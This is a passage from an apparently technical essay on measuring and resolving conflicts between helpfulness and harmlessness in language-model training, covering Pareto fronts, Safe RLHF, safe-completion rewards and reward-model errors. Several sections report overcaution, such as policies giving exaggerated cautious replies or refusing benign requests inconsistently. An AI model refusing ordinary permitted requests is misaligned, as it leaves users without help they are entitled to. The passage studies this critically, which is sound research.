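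Two more models, each trained on one objective alone, mark the ends of the range. The helpfulness model averaged 9.52 for helpfulness and −11.77 for harmlessness. The harmlessness model, which refused most prompts, averaged −7.21 and 13.05. On a straight line between them, a model with a helpfulness of 7.48 would have a harmlessness of −8.7. Li and colleagues' main method, which sets the weights from the gradients during training, reached a harmlessness of 7.92 at that level of helpfulness. It kept 88% of the range in helpfulness and 79% in harmlessness, so the two objectives are far from zero-sum on these prompts. However, the same reward models scored responses in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from responses that score well because of errors in those models.

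*Rewarded soups* (2023) introduced a way to get the whole curve from only two training runs. One trains a model for each objective, then averages their parameters as $\lambda\,\theta_H + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_S$ for as many values of $\lambda$ as one likes. However, the merged models are worse than models trained on weighted rewards. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the curve from weighted rewards lay entirely outside the curve from merged models, so a researcher who had only the merged models would overestimate the conflict.

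Li and colleagues also proposed P-GAPO, which divides each objective's gradient by its length before weighting it:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\left(\lambda\,\frac{\nabla J_H}{\|\nabla J_H\|} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\nabla J_S}{\|\nabla J_S\|}\right)$$

$J_H$ and $J_S$ are the helpfulness and harmlessness objectives that training maximises. P-GAPO mostly did better than weighted rewards at the balanced weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. But the weights don't mean the same thing in the two methods. If the helpfulness gradient is three times as long as the harmlessness gradient, a P-GAPO weight of 0.5 on helpfulness has the same effect at that step as a reward weight of 0.25.

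### The average of many fronts

Suppose a developer could choose the response to each prompt separately. The best possible average of the weighted score is then the average of each prompt's best:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[w\,r_H + (1-w)\,r_S\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{y}\,\big(w\,r_H(x,y) + (1-w)\,r_S(x,y)\big)\Big]$$

Each point on the overall front is therefore the average of the points that the same weight picks out on the individual prompts' fronts.

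An example test set consists of equal shares of prompt A, the question about household cleaners, and prompt B, the request for a home address. For B, the refusal has a weighted score of $2w + 9(1-w)$ and the address has $9w$, so the address scores higher once $w$ exceeds $9/16$, or about 0.56. For A, by the same arithmetic, the highest-scoring response changes at $w = 0.125$ and again at $w = 0.80$.

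| Weight on helpfulness | Answer to A | Answer to B | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | Refusal | Refusal | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.125 to 0.56 | List | Refusal | 5 | 8 |
| 0.56 to 0.80 | List | Address | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Above 0.80 | Full explanation | Address | 9 | 1.5 |

Joining the four points gives a curve with three straight segments. The middle one, from (5, 8) to (8.5, 3.5), comes entirely from B, because the answer to A is the list at both ends. The other two come from A. A segment's steepness doesn't indicate which prompt is responsible for it. The steepest segment, where harmlessness falls four points for each point of helpfulness gained, comes from A.

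The curve alone does not show whether the middle segment came from a few prompts with large trade-offs or many with small ones. In a test set of 8,200 prompts, switching the answer to a single prompt like B would change the average harmlessness by about 0.001.

The curve can have a large bulge even when most prompts have no answer that does well on both objectives. Suppose a model can only comply with or refuse each of two prompts. Complying with the first gains 9 points of helpfulness and loses 4.5 of harmlessness, while complying with the second gains 4.5 and loses 9. A model that complies only with the first prompt achieves two-thirds of the overall range on both objectives, whereas a straight line between refusing both and complying with both would allow only half.

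*Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) provides a real example. From the roughly 90,000 prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF, it kept the 3,552 whose two responses differed in severity of harm and whose more helpful response was the less safe one. That is about 4%, far below the share of conflicting pairs in BeaverTails, but requiring a difference in severity makes the filter stricter. Although every remaining prompt forced a choice between the more helpful response and the safer one, a method that combined a model focused on helpfulness with a guardian model did better on average than choosing between the two models at random. The gain presumably came from accepting the less safe response where it added much helpfulness for little harm.

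Researchers often reduce a curve to its hypervolume, the area of all outcomes that at least one of its points dominates, measured from a chosen worst point. With (0, 0) as the worst point, the four points in the table have a hypervolume of 53.75. Changing the units of either score multiplies every hypervolume by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which curve has the larger one, but changing the worst point can. Moving it to (5, 0) reduces the hypervolume to 13, because the two points with helpfulness of 5 or less no longer count. Hypervolume is useful for comparing training methods, but it discards even the limited information in the curve's shape.

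### Why the ideal curve bulges outward

Suppose one policy averages $(h_1, s_1)$ and another averages $(h_2, s_2)$. A developer can answer each request with the first policy with probability $p$ and with the second otherwise. This combination is itself a policy, with average scores of

$$\big(p\,h_1 + (1-p)\,h_2,\;\; p\,s_1 + (1-p)\,s_2\big)$$

Any point on the straight line between two achievable outcomes is therefore achievable, so the front can be straight or bulge outward but can't have a dent. A dent in a measured curve comes from noise or imperfect training, and the developer could do better by choosing at random between the models on either side of it.

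No weight selects the middle response to B, for the same reason. Naming the neighbourhood scores 5 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness. Giving the address three times in seven and refusing otherwise also averages 5 for helpfulness, but 5.1 for harmlessness. Few people would prefer a model that gives out a private person's address 43% of the time to one that never gives more than the neighbourhood. Averaging lets an occasional serious harm count the same as a milder harm every time, so the front can leave out the compromise that people would choose.

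### The exchange rate in Safe RLHF

Instead of choosing a weight, a developer can set a minimum level of safety and let training find the weight. Dai and colleagues designed Safe RLHF to do this. Their harmlessness model, with its boundary between safe and unsafe responses at zero, is a cost model, so higher scores mean more harm. Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. That is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limit the average instead:

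$$\max_{\theta}\; J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

$J_R$ is the average helpfulness reward, and $d$ makes the limit stricter or looser. Training minimises $-J_R + \lambda J_C$ over the policy's parameters while adjusting the multiplier $\lambda$ after each step:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C(\theta_k)$$

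If the average cost is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises and training puts more emphasis on safety. If it is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls. With the multiplier at $\lambda$, reducing the cost by one point counts as much as gaining $\lambda$ points of helpfulness. This corresponds to a helpfulness weight of $w = 1/(1+\lambda)$.

Suppose a developer requires an average harmlessness of at least 6 on prompts A and B. The ideal policy gives the list for A, which scores 7, so B's answers need to average only 5, and the policy can give out the address in four cases out of nine. The multiplier is 7/9, or 0.78, which corresponds to the weight of 0.56 at which B's answer switches. Any required average between 3.5 and 8 would give the same multiplier. The final multiplier is therefore a clue to the exchange rate at which some prompts are about to switch, although it doesn't identify them. The example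 also shows the weakness of limiting an average, since a safe answer to one prompt can offset a dangerous answer to another.

Something similar seems to have happened when Li and colleagues applied Safe RLHF to Mistral. The starting model had an average harmlessness of 1.78, which already satisfied a limit of zero, even though about 31% of its responses were unsafe. After training, the average was 1.83 and about 32% were unsafe. Li and colleagues suspect that the multiplier fell so quickly that training barely optimized for safety. When the limit isn't binding, the multiplier is unrelated to the trade-off.

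Dai and colleagues had better results with a weaker starting model, Alpaca-7B. Over three rounds of training with new data, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators rated the model much more helpful. The original model must have been far inside the front, with plenty of room to improve on both objectives.

They also compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. In GPT-4's evaluations, very high and very low weights improved one objective but worsened the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than Safe RLHF. This suggests either that the fixed-weight runs fell short of the Pareto front, perhaps because a changing weight makes training easier, or that the best weight lay between those tested. Safe RLHF can't have gone beyond the front, because in the ideal case some fixed weight, or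 a random mix of policies, could also reach its solution.

### Watching which answers change

To move from the curve to individual prompts, a researcher can give the same prompts to models trained at different weights and record how the answers change. In the ideal case, this separates B from A. The answer to A changes twice, but between weights of 0.125 and 0.80 it is the list, which does well on both objectives. The answer to B jumps from one extreme to the other, losing nine points of harmlessness, and no weight gives an answer that is close to the best on both. A researcher should therefore look for prompts where a change in weight makes a large difference and no weight gives a good compromise, because the answer can also change on prompts like A.

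These jumps also explain why people often complain that weighted rewards are sensitive to the chosen weights. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) lists this sensitivity among the main difficulties. In the example, raising the weight from 0.55 to 0.57 lowers average harmlessness from 8 to 3.5.

Few examples have been published. Chen and colleagues give replies from two models, trained with harmlessness weights of 0.8 and 0.5. Both models declined to write a sexually explicit scene between two adults. On a benign request for personal advice, both told the user to apologise, listen and change their behaviour, though the 0.8 model had a more cautious and supportive tone. Neither pair of replies shows a conflict. If a model would write the sexual scene at some helpfulness weight, that weight is presumably above 0.5, so a search for conflicts needs to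 cover a wide range of weights.

Answers also vary by chance. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, examined a single model that receives the weights in its prompt, which avoids training a separate model for each. The rewards for its answers varied a lot even at the same weights, and overlapped heavily between different weights. A researcher who sampled only one answer per weight would mistake much of this variation for an effect of the weight. Sampling several answers at each weight lets the researcher check whether the difference between weights exceeds the variation within them.

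Xie and colleagues' solution would be a poor choice for finding conflicts. They add a term to the training loss that rewards the model for answers from which the weights can be inferred. This makes the model easier to steer, but it also encourages the model to vary its answers to prompts such as A, for which the same answer is best across most of the range.

### Why trained models fall short of the ideal

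Real training can't optimise each prompt separately. One reason is the KL penalty, which makes the answer to B change gradually instead of jumping. The ratio between the probabilities of the address and the refusal is

$$\frac{\pi(\text{address})}{\pi(\text{refusal})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{address})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{refusal})}\; \exp\!\left(\frac{16w - 9}{\beta}\right)$$

If the reference model gives both responses equally often, they are still equally likely at $w = 0.56$. But if it refuses nine times as often as it gives the address, and $\beta = 1$, the two become equally likely only at a weight of about 0.70. The weight at which an answer changes thus depends on both the scores and how often the reference model gives each response. The speed of the change depends on the reward covariance under the current policy, divided by $\beta$. Because the policy always gives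 some probability to inferior responses, its average scores lie inside the front.

The other reason is that all prompts share the same parameters. Suppose a model can't tell A from B and can only learn how readily to answer. If it refuses both, it averages 1.5 for helpfulness and 8.5 for harmlessness. If it gives the list for A and the address for B, it averages 8.5 and 3.5. Anything in between lies on the straight line connecting these outcomes, so at a helpfulness of 5 the model has a harmlessness of 6, where a model that could tell the prompts apart would have 8. The hypervolume of the two end points is 37.25, compared with 53.75 for the ideal front. The curve looks like a severe conflict between the objectives because the model can't learn to give the good compromise that exists for half of the prompts without also giving out the address.

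To estimate how much of the gap comes from training, a researcher can draw each prompt's front directly by sampling many responses, scoring them on both objectives and choosing the best one at each weighting of the two. The average over prompts shows what the model could achieve by always choosing the best of its own samples. Choosing by score biases this average somewhat upward, because the top-scoring response is often one whose score is too high by mistake. Limited sampling can also bias it downward, because the best response may not be in the sample.

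### Whether more samples raise the ceiling

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, looked for such responses by having a model answer each safety-related prompt 16, 32 and 64 times. A language model rated the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and a separate classifier judged whether they were safe. More than 30% of the answers got the lowest helpfulness score, and the helpfulness ceiling did not change as the number of samples grew.

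Using more samples also did little to improve training. Huang and colleagues built preference pairs from the samples and used DPO to train models on these pairs and helpfulness data. Whether trained with 16, 32 or 64 samples, the models were harmless on more than 99% of test prompts and beat the comparison answers on helpfulness 53–54% of the time. Huang and colleagues conclude that the prompt limits the scores any response can reach.

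The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. All the samples came from the same model, so the ceiling may come from the model rather than the prompt. If a model gives a safe and helpful answer once in a thousand attempts, 64 samples will include one for only about 6% of prompts. Another model, or the same model after training on safe-completions (answers that help as far as is safe), might give such answers regularly. Vu and colleagues report an answer of this kind to the phishing request, a refusal that includes legitimate guidance.

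The way Huang and colleagues report the scores adds to the doubt. They compare the distribution of scores at each number of samples, but if this distribution covers all the answers, it should stay about the same however many are drawn. The relevant figure is the score of the most helpful safe answer to each prompt. Some of the ceiling also comes from how the rating instructions define helpfulness. They define it as fulfilling the user's request and forbid any deduction for illegal or dangerous content, so a safe alternative to a phishing site is bound to score poorly.

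MORA, Huang and colleagues' remedy, changes the training prompts. A language model merges each harmful request with an unrelated harmless one, so that the best answer refuses one part and helps with the other. With 5,856 of these examples in place of the ordinary safety data, the trained model was harmless on 96.54% of test prompts and won 79.13% of the helpfulness comparisons. Two competing methods were about as harmless, at 94–95%, but won only 69–70%. Nobody had rewritten the test prompts, so the competing methods had not reached the limit that those prompts impose.

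However, the test measured helpfulness on ordinary requests and harmlessness on a separate set of harmful ones. If a model could treat each prompt separately, it would help with every ordinary request and refuse every harmful one, and there would be no trade-off. A curve from such a test shows how much training on one kind of prompt affects behaviour on the other. It can't show a conflict within a prompt, because no prompt contributes to both scores.

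### Agents on a straight line

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a trade-off can appear without a lasting conflict. The study tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, on 144 simulated tasks, most of them legitimate requests with some risk. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without naming the new dose. An untrained agent made up a dose and entered it, scoring 1 out of 3 for safety and 3 out of 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, the agent asked for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

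Plaut trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using DPO on safety, on helpfulness, on one and then the other, or on the average of both scores. Plaut trained on half of the tasks and tested on the other half, and a different language model scored the tests from the one that labelled the training data. Across all the models and training methods, the changes in safety and helpfulness fell close to a single downward-sloping line, which accounted for 77% of the variance, or 75% when Plaut trained larger adapters.

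The table shows Plaut's results for the runs with the weaker KL penalty, averaged over the four models and both scoring models. It also includes GPT-5.1, which supplied some of the training examples, for comparison.

| Training | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.22 | 1.35 |
| Helpfulness | 2.21 | 1.48 |
| Safety | 1.48 | 2.39 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 1.62 | 2.24 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 1.58 | 2.13 |
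| Both together | 1.67 | 2.13 |
| GPT-5.1 (not trained by Plaut) | 2.54 | 2.35 |

Training on both objectives together gave almost exactly the same result as using the original models for a quarter of the tasks and the safety-trained models for the rest. The training data did contain examples of better behaviour, in which an agent uses its tools to find a safe approach and then acts, typically scoring 3 on both objectives. Helpfulness and safety were also almost uncorrelated across the data ($R^2$ of 0.01), so the trade-off line must come largely from the models or the training method. The models seem to behave like the imaginary model that can only learn how readily to answer, except that they learn how readily to act.

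The study doesn't show whether better training would have moved the models off the trade-off line. For training on both objectives, Plaut had only 2,093 or 3,580 preference pairs, depending on the scoring model, compared with more than 10,000 for each objective alone. Plaut made three passes through the smaller datasets instead of one, but that may not have made up the difference. Helpfulness training also didn't make the original models more helpful on average, which fits Plaut's concern that it may not have worked well.

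## Telling lasting conflicts from products of data, model or reward error

A method may flag a prompt as a conflict because no response can do well on both objectives. But a faulty reward model, labeled data that never included a good answer, or a model too small to learn one could produce the same measurement. To tell these causes apart, a researcher can change the reward model, the data, or the model size one at a time and see whether the conflict goes away.

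### Four checks

The table lists four checks, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | Result that points to an error or a limitation | What the opposite result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rescore the same responses with other reward models | The conflict disappears, so the first scores were probably wrong | All the reward models may share an error |
| Look for a response that does well on both objectives, using a stronger model or a human writer | Someone finds one, so the conflict isn't lasting | A better response may exist that nobody has tried |
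| Train a copy of the model on each objective alone | An objective does just as badly alone, so the other objective isn't the cause | Each does well alone but not together, so they interfere in this model, though a good response may still exist |
| Repeat the measurement at another model size | The conflict shrinks in a larger model, so the smaller one lacked capacity | Bad labels, reward errors and a lasting conflict all remain possible |

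Only the search for a better response can refute the claim that a conflict is lasting. The other checks help explain why a particular model has trouble. The researcher should set the threshold for a good response before searching, because it is too easy to change once the candidate responses have been collected.

### Rescoring, and the labels behind the scores

Extra reward models don't help if they share the first one's mistakes, which often come from the labels. Anthropic's early data is an example. At one stage, many of the policies Bai and colleagues trained gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

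Bai and colleagues traced this partly to how they collected the harmlessness labels. Because each conversation continued from the reply a worker picked as more harmful, the data never showed what a good reply to a harmful request looks like beyond the first turn. A bare refusal was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and learning when to refuse is easier than learning to be helpful. A better reply might explain why the request is harmful and try to talk the user out of it. Bai and colleagues called a model that does this a "hostage negotiator", but a model couldn't learn to do it from their labels.

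They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and planned to have workers choose the best reply in future data collection. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up from the same group, attributes the problem more directly to crowdworkers rewarding evasive replies to harmful requests. It aimed to reduce the tension by training an assistant that always engages and explains its refusals.

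An outside audit supports this account. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the replies marked as preferred in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model declined for safety reasons or explained the harm. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, but less so than the alternative. These figures depend on the auditors' judgment, but good replies could be common only if a large share of those judgments were wrong.

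A reward model trained on these pairs has few examples of replies that are both safe and useful, and training ten more models on the same pairs with different seeds wouldn't add more. Researchers can check whether this affects a flagged prompt by reading the preferred replies to similar prompts in the training data. If none of those replies is both safe and useful, they need human judges or a reward model trained on other data.

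Reward models trained on other data can also misjudge replies. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) scored five kinds of reply, from flat refusal to full compliance, with five widely used reward models and GPT-4o. On requests that looked harmful, two of the reward models ranked full compliance first whatever the user's stated motive, while others ranked it lower. Among the refusal styles, the reward models often gave the lowest score to partial compliance, which offers general information without actionable detail, but 480 people who rated such replies preferred it to every other style of refusal.

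Several reward models could therefore agree that there is a conflict because they all underrate the compromise of partial compliance. But their low scores aren't clearly a mistake. Zheng and colleagues defined partial compliance as deliberately vague, with no admission that the model is holding back, and a grader who cares about honesty might well mark it down.

### Searching for a better response

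A failed search shows only that good responses are rare from one source. If a model gives a good response with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent samples contain none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the usual upper limit:

$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{n}$$

Huang and colleagues drew at most 64 samples per prompt in their test for a ceiling. Even if all 64 failed, that would show only that $p$ is probably below about 5%.

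If people write the new responses, people should also judge them, because a reward model trained only on model-generated text may misjudge human writing. Bai and colleagues' reward models were trained this way, and they scored a subtly inaccurate answer about US elections that Anthropic researchers had written much higher than an honest admission of ignorance. Bai and colleagues suspect that such text was too unlike the training data. Human-written responses aren't always better, either, since crowdworkers preferred the best model's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time.

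OpenAI has in effect built this search into training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how the company's earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse depending on the user's apparent intent, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 model received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. It answered one in full and flatly refused the other, which was worded slightly more suspiciously.

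Safe-completion training instead rewards the most helpful response that stays within the safety policy. It starts with examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a high-level answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has $s = 0$ and earns nothing, however helpful it is. Helpfulness can be direct, if the response does what the user asked, or indirect, if it serves the user's underlying goals through safe alternatives or a well-explained refusal. A high score on either is enough.

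Multiplying scores can favour compromises that no weighted sum would select. Prompt B requests a home address. With its invented scores divided by ten, the product is 0 for giving the address, 0.18 for refusing and 0.20 for naming only the neighbourhood. Whether favouring the neighbourhood answer is an improvement depends on its safety score, $s$. If revealing the neighbourhood counts as a clear violation of the policy, $s$ falls to zero and refusing scores highest.

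Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, designed to differ only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training but differed from o3 in many other ways. For the human evaluation, three to five reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared each pair of answers to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour.

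| Model | Responses judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The controlled pair is good evidence that the refusal-trained model could have become more helpful without becoming less safe. An automated evaluation on about 9,000 safety-related prompts gave similar results. Safety improved on dual-use requests, which could serve good or bad ends, and stayed about the same on benign and malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two versions were equally safe, but the new version's safe responses were about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale.

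The largest gain was on malicious prompts, where the helpfulness of safe responses rose by more than a point. But a model can gain a point or more just by refusing more constructively, because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 point, a refusal with safety education 2, and concrete alternatives that advance the user's goal 3.

Research suggests that good compromises are often available but that models don't find them reliably. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each worded with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious purpose. When a model answered both the benign and the ambiguous version safely, its answer to the ambiguous one was only 0.04 less helpful on a 0-to-1 scale. This comparison excludes cases where the model answered unsafely, which may include the real dilemmas.

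Uppaal and colleagues also gave each model five wordings of every ambiguous request. In about a quarter of cases, some wordings got a safe answer and others an unsafe one. In those cases the model could give a safe answer, though not necessarily a useful one. Rewording a flagged prompt is an easy first step before turning to a stronger model.

Models' high-level answers to ambiguous requests, the compromise that OpenAI often uses, were unsafe 58% of the time, compared with 52% for direct answers and 19% for concrete answers that first recast the request as a safer task. Models may have reserved high-level answers for the most dangerous requests, so these rates don't show that vagueness itself adds risk. But researchers still have to check whether a vague answer is safe. In a comparison with human ratings, the automated grader underestimated the harm of answers to ambiguous requests by 0.7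 on a scale from 0 to 3, so all three rates may be too low.

### Training on each objective alone

If helpfulness stays low on a prompt even when the model is trained only for helpfulness, harmlessness training can't be the cause. Lu and Jiang used such single-objective runs to distinguish interference between objectives from unstable training.

Tanwar and Atanasova made this comparison for reward models. They started from three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, two families of small language models. From each, they trained separate reward models on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, the harmlessness half and both halves together. They repeated each training run with three random seeds, which gave 54 reward models. They tested these on 17 helpfulness tasks and 8 harmlessness tasks from three public benchmarks.

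Their main measure is retention. If $C_H$, $C_S$ and $C_{HS}$ are the sets of test items that the helpfulness, harmlessness and mixed models get right, then

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{|C_{HS} \cap (C_H \cup C_S)|}{|C_H \cup C_S|}$$

Average retention was 0.57 on the helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on the harmlessness tasks. Retention was 0.96 on one ordinary instruction-following test but 0.24 on an adversarial one designed to penalise answers that only look helpful. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that joint training loses much of what the specialised models had learned.

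I think these averages exaggerate the loss. The two specialised models often pick opposite responses, so one of them is right on most items, and retention is close to the mixed model's plain accuracy. On the helpfulness tasks, the mixed models averaged 50%, only one point below the helpfulness models. On the harmlessness tasks, they averaged 61%, ten points below the harmlessness models.

The mixed models look considerably better on XSTest, which contains both requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that contain alarming words.

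| Training data | Accuracy where refusing is right | Accuracy where answering is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Harmlessness | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

On this test, the specialised models seem to have learned little more than a general preference for answering or for refusing. Only the mixed models could often tell which requests to answer and which to refuse. So disagreement between a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model of this kind is weak evidence that a prompt poses a dilemma.

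Tanwar and Atanasova then looked inside the models for the source of the tension. For each objective, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation and set their activations to zero. In the harmlessness models, this lowered accuracy by 22 to 27 points on tests where refusing is right and raised it by 25 to 27 points on two tests where answering is right. The helpfulness models lost about 7 points on helpfulness tasks and gained about 5 on harmlessness tasks. The researchers take these results as evidence that such neurons promote one objective and suppress the other.

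A loss of signal could explain much of this more simply. Any model that loses much of its signal would drift towards guessing, so it would improve wherever it had been doing worse than chance. One of the benchmarks consists of 17 tests with two responses per item, so guessing would be right half the time. Switching off the neurons moved 33 of the specialised models' 34 average accuracies closer to 50%. Tanwar and Atanasova also found that the reward scores shrank towards zero, as would be expected if the models had lost signal.

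The neurons selected for helpfulness and harmlessness overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons picked at random from the same layers. The shared neurons made up less than 5% of the total, but switching them off in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one objective lowered it by at most 1.2 points.

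Tanwar and Atanasova tested what the shared neurons do by copying the neurons' activations from each specialised model into the mixed model, a technique called activation patching. They scored a task +1 if both copies changed the result in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.375 for randomly chosen neurons. The same neurons can shift the mixed model's results in either direction, depending on which specialised model supplies the activations. On helpfulness tasks the average was −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons, so there is little sign of opposition.

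Patching shows where the two kinds of training interact in these models. But one specialised model tends to favour answering and the other refusing, so we should expect their activations to have opposite effects on safety tests. A model could show this opposition even if every prompt had an excellent response. The models are also small by current standards, and they learned from HH-RLHF data, whose harmlessness half contains few good replies.

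### Repeating at another size

Tanwar and Atanasova's figures suggest that much of the tension depends on size. The table shows each model's accuracy on held-out pairs of the kind it was trained on.

| Base model | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% |
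| GPT-2 small | 69.2% | 70.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3% | 72.0% | 68.2% |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1% | 72.1% | 64.7% |

For SmolLM2, the performance drop from training on both objectives shrinks from about six points to about one. GPT-2 large does not follow this pattern, but its mixed-training results varied far more between seeds than any other model's.

Bai and colleagues had found the same trend over a much wider range, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. When they raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest reward model and by 1.5% in the largest. Larger models were also less sensitive to the proportions of the two kinds of data. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. Too little capacity for a second task can't fully explain the trend, since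 adding summarization data did not lower accuracy on helpfulness and harmlessness.

A conflict that appears only in a small model probably comes from the model's inability to tell prompts apart. But a larger model can't make up for bad labels. Bai and colleagues diagnosed their over-cautious training in a 52-billion-parameter policy that had learned exactly what the harmlessness scores rewarded.

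### Whether a conflict that disappears was ever real

If the search finds a response that does well on both objectives, one can argue that the objectives only seemed to conflict because the model hadn't learned to give that response. For prompt A, the question about household cleaners, the list of dangerous combinations is an example. Once the model learns to give such a response, the trade-off ends without anyone having to value safety or helpfulness less.

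The conflict still had real effects while it lasted, because users got worse answers until the model learned the better one. A developer who dismissed the measurement as an error would also have had no reason to look for the list. These are good reasons to take local conflicts seriously, but they don't show that the conflicts are lasting.

A harder problem arises when the new response scores well only because the definition of helpfulness has changed. Suppose a model declines to give out the home address in prompt B but suggests contacting the person through their employer. This response might score 3 out of 10 for helpfulness if that means doing what the user asked, but 7 if indirect help counts. With a 7 for helpfulness and a 9 for harmlessness, the prompt now looks much like A, even though the user still doesn't have the address. The 7 seems fair if the user wants to return a lost wallet,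 but too high if they need to visit in person.

Safe-completions changed the definitions of both helpfulness and harmlessness. Indirect help counts towards the reward, and OpenAI's revised policy on illicit behaviour treats a response as unsafe only if it meaningfully facilitates harm, which allows some answers that the old policy ruled out. The gains can't all come from redefinition, because human reviewers who never saw the policy still found the new models at least as safe and more helpful. But they compared these models with ones trained to refuse, not with full compliance. Zheng and colleagues' participants rated both refusals and full compliance, and they liked full compliance best whatever motive the study assigned them, so a better refusal narrows the gap in helpfulness but doesn't close it.

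Some methods don't try to resolve the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses. These refusals may be much more useful than bare ones, but they still withhold what the user asked for.

A practical approach is to keep the original scoring fixed while searching for new responses, and to score direct and indirect help separately. If a new response scores well on direct help, the conflict only seemed lasting because the original set of responses lacked one like it. If it scores well only on indirect help, the conflict remains, and a developer who prefers that response has decided to give less weight to the user's literal request. That decision will often be right, but more training data or a larger model can't replace it.

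## Removing, keeping or reweighting the conflicting examples

If the examples that a method flags cause the trade-off, training without them or giving them less weight should change it, so changing the training data in this way also tests the measurement. The results of the two most detailed tests on conflicting preference pairs seem inconsistent. In one, the conflicting pairs caused all of the loss in harmlessness. In the other, leaving them out made the models worse.

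### Removing the inconsistent pairs

Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Consistency*, proposed training only on pairs whose preferred response wins on every objective. They call a pair reward-consistent if

$$r_j(x,y^+) > r_j(x,y^-) \quad \text{for every objective } j$$

This is the sign test, applied to pairs that already have a label. In HelpSteer2, a dataset that people labelled for helpfulness and related qualities, the preferred response failed to beat the other on harmlessness in 40% of pairs. The published version, *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), instead reports that 60% of pairs fail when both helpfulness and harmlessness count. If the same reward models produced both figures, the extra 20 points are pairs where the helpfulness model's scores contradict the human label, which reflects an error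 in the scores or the label rather than a conflict between objectives.

Xu and colleagues support the definition with a lemma about methods such as MODPO, a multi-objective version of DPO that trains on one objective's labels and takes the other objective from a reward model. Let $G_1$ be the gradient for the first objective alone, and let $\Delta G_2$ be the change when training also considers the second. Then, ignoring ties,

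$$G_1 \cdot \Delta G_2 \ge 0 \iff \text{the pair is reward-consistent}$$

The proof rests on the form of the gradient for one pair:

$$-\frac{\beta}{w_1}\,\sigma\!\Big(\hat r(x,y^-) - \hat r(x,y^+) + \frac{w_2}{w_1}\,\Delta r_2\Big)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

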